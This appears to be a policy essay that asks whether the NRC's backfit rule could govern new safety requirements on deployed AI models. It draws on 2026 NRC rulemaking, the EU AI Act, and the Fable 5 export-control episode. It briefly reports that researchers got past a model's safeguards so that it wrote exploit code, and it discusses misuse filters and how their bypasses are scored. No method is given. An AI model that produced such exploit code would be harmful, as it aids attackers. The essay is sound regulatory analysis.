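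The NRC's response to section 5(f) is part of a much larger, 553-page proposal published on 16 July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the new thresholds would cover changes during construction and operation. They would apply to plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence under Part 52 or Part 53 of the agency's regulations. Part 52 lets the NRC approve a standard design in advance and issue one licence to build and run a plant. The NRC finalised Part 53, a newer route, in March 2026.

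Plants under these procedures have issue finality, a parallel protection against reopening matters the NRC has settled. It is already stricter than the backfit rule in one respect, because the NRC cannot order a change to the certified part of a single plant's design just because the change would be a worthwhile improvement. The NRC must show that compliance or adequate protection requires the change, and that special circumstances exist. It has more grounds for amending the certified design itself for every plant that uses it. One of these grounds is that the change would increase standardisation. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) singled out the plan to remove that ground.

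Removing that ground would make designs somewhat more stable, but it would not affect the exceptions that critics on either side complain about most. The new thresholds also would not apply to most existing plants, because operating US power reactors other than Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are licensed under the older Part 50, where the backfit rule applies. New reactors built under Part 50 would be subject to that rule too. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save $1.86 billion before discounting, but that total includes savings from longer licences, simpler siting and many other changes, so it is weak evidence of the thresholds' value.

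The September proposal, docket NRC-2025-1138, bears more directly on existing plants. gHale's summary, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), says one of the proposal's aims is to update how the NRC "establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities", which is what the backfit rule governs. The summary gives no new test or threshold, so it does not show whether the general test would become harder to pass or the exceptions narrower. According to the NRC's list of rulemakings, the proposal would amend Parts 50, 52, 70 and 72, among others. All four contain provisions on backfitting or issue finality, so a coordinated revision is plausible. But the proposal also covers decommissioning, reporting and earthquake design, which could explain many of the parts listed.

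Neither proposal was final in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major reactor rule completed under the order was a different one, which lets applicants reuse test data from Department of Energy and military reactor programmes. According to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Nuclear News, 2026), the NRC was expected to post the final version of the July proposal in December. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) listed planned publication dates of 26 February 2027 for the July proposal and 31 March 2027 for the September one. Both dates fall after the order's eighteen-month deadline in November 2026.

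The rewrite has also shown that the backfit rule limits new requirements but offers little protection against removing too many, because it doesn't cover most relaxations. In a letter of 18 September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents, and questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated their cumulative effect on safety. The committee supported more efficient regulation but gave the agency 15 days to list every requirement it had changed or expected to change, and to justify each material change or removal already made.

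## Applying the rule to AI models already in use, 2023 to 2026

Writers on AI policy often mention the NRC, but they nearly always mean its licensing process. They very rarely, if ever, use the backfit rule explicitly. Proposals for licensing AI tend to cover approval in detail, with less on how a regulator may add requirements afterwards. The arguments for and against borrowing the rule therefore come mostly from related debates.

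### Who cites nuclear regulation, and why

By 2023, advocates of licensing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, were citing power generation as a precedent alongside aviation, medicines and banking. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) name the NRC as one of three agencies to learn from, mainly for accident prevention. Reactors must have features that limit accidents, and developers would need equivalents, such as keeping a model off outside networks and preventing its theft. Mark and Scher also raise two legal points that matter for backfits: administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and regulators should define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. For reactors, the backfit rule sets cut-off dates that determine when protection begins.

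*From Principles to Rules* (2024) uses the NRC as an example of an agency that issues detailed rules for obtaining a licence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that developers use internally, comes closer to the backfit rule, which is in Part 50. It cites many sections of that part, including those on licence applications, inspections and incident reports.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) covers what follows approval in more detail, though its proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration. The regulator would issue "instructions for continued safety" with each approval, and approvals would not need regular renewal. The regulator and the developer would retest the model periodically, using the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities. The developer would report incidents and give notice before retraining the model against a new threat. The regulator could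 inspect the developer, fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval. These steps could reveal that a model needs a new safeguard, but they include no test for deciding whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

Some opponents of AI licensing reject the nuclear comparison. They argue that regulators burdened reactors until companies stopped building them, and that the same would happen to AI. The history of reactor costs partly supports them, but their argument is against heavy licensing. The backfit rule restrains the regulator, so people who fear that requirements will accumulate have good reason to want something like it. Ball (2025) proposes that, instead of a licensing agency, government-authorised private bodies certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Even then, someone would have to decide what happens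 to certified developers when a private body tightens its standards.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, raised a different objection to the comparison in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023). Khlaaf argued that people who likened AI to nuclear dangers relied on a hypothetical risk, the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence. Khlaaf nevertheless draws on nuclear safety practice, and in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf argue against loosening nuclear regulation for the benefit of the AI industry. They defend the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any extra dose of radiation raises cancer risk proportionately. The NRC's dollar value per person-rem depends on this model. If the NRC abandoned it, the agency would calculate smaller benefits for many backfits, even if the backfit rule stayed the same.

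### How obligations on deployed models change now

The European Union relies mainly on fixed dates to decide how new rules apply to existing models. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with obligations that newer models had to meet from the start. Under European Commission guidelines, these providers need not retrain an older model if doing so is impossible or a disproportionate burden. Systems that the act classes as high-risk and that were in use before a cut-off date are mostly exempt from the new rules unless their design changes significantly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. If the cut-off moves with them, more systems will be exempt.

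Transition dates make it predictable when a known requirement will apply, but they don't help with newly discovered dangers. For those, the act lets the Commission demand safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The threshold for demanding safeguards is the nearest European counterpart to the backfit rule's substantial increase, though it concerns the size of the danger rather than the improvement a safeguard would bring.

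In June 2026, US federal law did not require developers to obtain approval for their AI models, so the government had no approvals to reopen. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models. The order included a disclaimer of any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models already in use.

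According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

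The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the export controls. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders have only one side's technical evidence. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day under "a fragile truce" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

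The legal basis was also unusual. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls as unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export control law as a strained fit for the purpose. One difficulty is that in May 2025 the administration itself had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

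The Atlantic Council reports that, in exchange for the models' return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private. After seeing this, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

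A developer whose model is offline is in much the same position as the utilities with idle reactors that GAO described, so its agreement to new obligations is weak evidence that they are worth having.

### An invented case

Suppose a country has an agency that licenses AI models under a copy of the backfit rule, and it approved a model six months ago. Researchers then discover a way of wording requests that gets the model to write working attack code. The agency wants the developer to add a misuse filter, a smaller model that blocks suspicious requests.

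The agency must first decide whether the filter is a backfit. The filter changes an approved product because of a new agency position, so it seems to qualify. But a developer may have updated its model several times in six months, whereas a reactor stays much the same between modifications. The agency would therefore need a record of what it approved and a rule about which updates create a new product.

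The compliance exception has a close AI counterpart, because developers make written safety commitments. If this developer promised in its application to block the technique, the agency could demand the filter without a cost analysis. If it promised only to meet the testing standards of the day, and the model met them, the exception would not apply under the reasoning in the Byron and Braidwood appeal. The reviewers made no factual mistake by those standards, and researchers learned something new afterward. A promise to resist all bypasses, including future ones, would bring almost any later demand under the exception.

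A new AI agency would have no counterpart to the NRC's adequate protection standard. The NRC can presume that a plant meeting its many regulations is safe enough, but the AI agency would have few regulations on which to base such a presumption. It could therefore reasonably classify the filter either as necessary for adequate protection or as an improvement beyond it.

If the filter goes beyond adequate protection, it must bring a substantial increase in safety. The agency can measure how often the filter stops the technique, but even one that always stops it may add little safety if attackers have other tools. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria that would help the agency judge the safety gain: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. A low score on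 all four would be a reason to reject even a cheap filter.

The cost comparison needs numbers, all of them invented here. The filter costs $2 million to build and $2 million a year to run. It wrongly blocks 20,000 harmless requests a day, and each one costs a user $1 in lost time, or $7.3 million a year. If the model stays in use for another year, the total is $11.3 million. The benefit depends on how often the bypass would lead to a serious attack, which nobody knows. The agency can still calculate how likely an attack would have to be for the filter to break even:

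break-even chance per year = cost ÷ (damage per attack × share of attacks prevented)

| Damage per attack | Share of attacks the filter prevents | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 90% | about 1 in 4 |
| $500 million | 90% | about 1 in 40 |
| $5 billion | 90% | about 1 in 400 |
| $500 million | 10%, because most attackers switch to other models | about 1 in 4 |

The filter works equally well in the second and last rows, but it is worth only a ninth as much in the last row, where attackers can easily use another model instead. This is why Anthropic's tests of other models matter so much. The discount rate hardly matters for a model with only a year of use left.

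The procedural steps transfer easily to AI. A senior official would approve the analysis, and the developer could appeal. The agency could not delay approval of the developer's next model while it analysed the filter. That protection may matter more in AI than in nuclear power, because a developer nearly always has another model in development.

### The case for borrowing the rule

A backfit rule would make regulation more predictable for developers. *Nuclear Power, Risk, and Retroactivity* describes backfitting as a form of retroactivity, which American law generally disfavours. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model under one set of expectations and then face another. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported in June 2026 that case-by-case federal interventions were causing major uncertainty across the industry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model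 disappear* complained similarly on behalf of customers, who lost a product they were already using. A backfit rule might not have stopped the June order, but it would have forced the government to document its reasons and state the ground it relied on.

The rule could also slow the accumulation of safeguards. Filters' errors add up, so five independent filters that each wrongly block 1 percent of requests would together wrongly block almost 5 percent. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider margin of caution than any of its earlier models, and the June filter then increased the number of false alarms. The rule would only partly solve this problem, because it makes the agency justify each addition but doesn't require anyone to review the total or remove a filter that has become useless.

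Safety advocates have their own reason to support the rule, because it requires a minimum level of safety regardless of cost. Restricting a popular model is expensive because so many people use it, so a pure cost-benefit test would make the most widely used models the hardest to restrict. The exception for adequate protection prevents this. A good argument for having the exception in law is that a government that wants its companies to win an international race would find it inconvenient.

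### Objections and replies

That floor is of little use if nobody can say where it is. Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. The NRC has managed without defining adequate protection, but it could rely on a large body of regulations. For AI, the terms of each model's approval could take the place of those regulations. Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would write a list of specific requirements for each model before approving it. The proposal ranks writing a comprehensive list among its hardest unsolved problems, so this remedy may take years.

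An AI regulator could partly work around the lack of accident frequencies. A break-even calculation doesn't need them, and for common harms such as fraud, incident reports on a widely used model could supply them faster than reactors did. Rare disasters are harder to handle. The NRC's commissioners rejected filtered vents when their staff relied on benefits that the staff couldn't quantify, and an AI regulator with the same discretion might reject most safeguards against catastrophes that have not happened yet. It would need to decide beforehand how much qualitative evidence is enough.

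A developer may replace a model before the agency finishes its analysis. Exelon's dispute over four reactors took eleven months, longer than some models remain the newest. In the invented case, the attack risk would have to be about 1 in 26 per year to justify the filter for a model with three months left, compared with 1 in 40 for a model with a year left. The difference is modest because most of the filter's costs are running costs, which stop when the developer retires the model. Slow analysis is therefore a bigger obstacle to applying the rule than a model's short remaining life.

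One reply is to act first, which the backfit rule already allows under its exceptions. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any suspension, and having emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The 30-day limit alone would not have changed the June episode, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested it. The Center for American Progress also accepts a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

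Another reply is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that models change too quickly to be a good target for regulation, while the large developers stay much the same. If the obligation to filter attack code applied to the developer, it would carry over to each new model. The agency would then have to estimate costs and benefits for models that do not exist yet, which is harder but avoids repeating the analysis every few months.

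Models can also have abilities that nobody noticed at approval, especially when users combine them with new tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan even say that no model is safe in itself, and that safety depends on continuous monitoring. The backfit rule can accommodate such discoveries, because new information can overturn the presumption of safety. A regulator could go further and write a continuing duty into every approval, but if that duty covered all future safeguards, every new safeguard would fall under the compliance exception and avoid the general test. It would be sensible to make testing and reporting a continuing duty, and to put each new safeguard through the general test.

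The rule places the burden of proof on NRC staff, and this part probably transfers worst to AI because the developer holds most of the relevant evidence, including the model, its test results and the records of how people use it. A regulator could instead require the developer to show that a safeguard is not worth its cost, once there is credible evidence of a danger. But developers might then stop looking for dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about rules triggered by dangerous properties, and the Atlantic Council warns that companies may share less if disclosure can lead to enforcement. Compulsory tests for every large developer, with full access for the regulator, would reduce that temptation.

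No version of the rule can reach every copy of a model whose weights are public. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A misuse filter usually runs alongside the model, so anyone with their own copy can leave it out. The regulator could still require filters from companies that host the model for others, and could set conditions on the developer's next release. For copies in circulation, only a review before publication is effective, so a regulator that expects to fix problems later should be stricter about approving such models.
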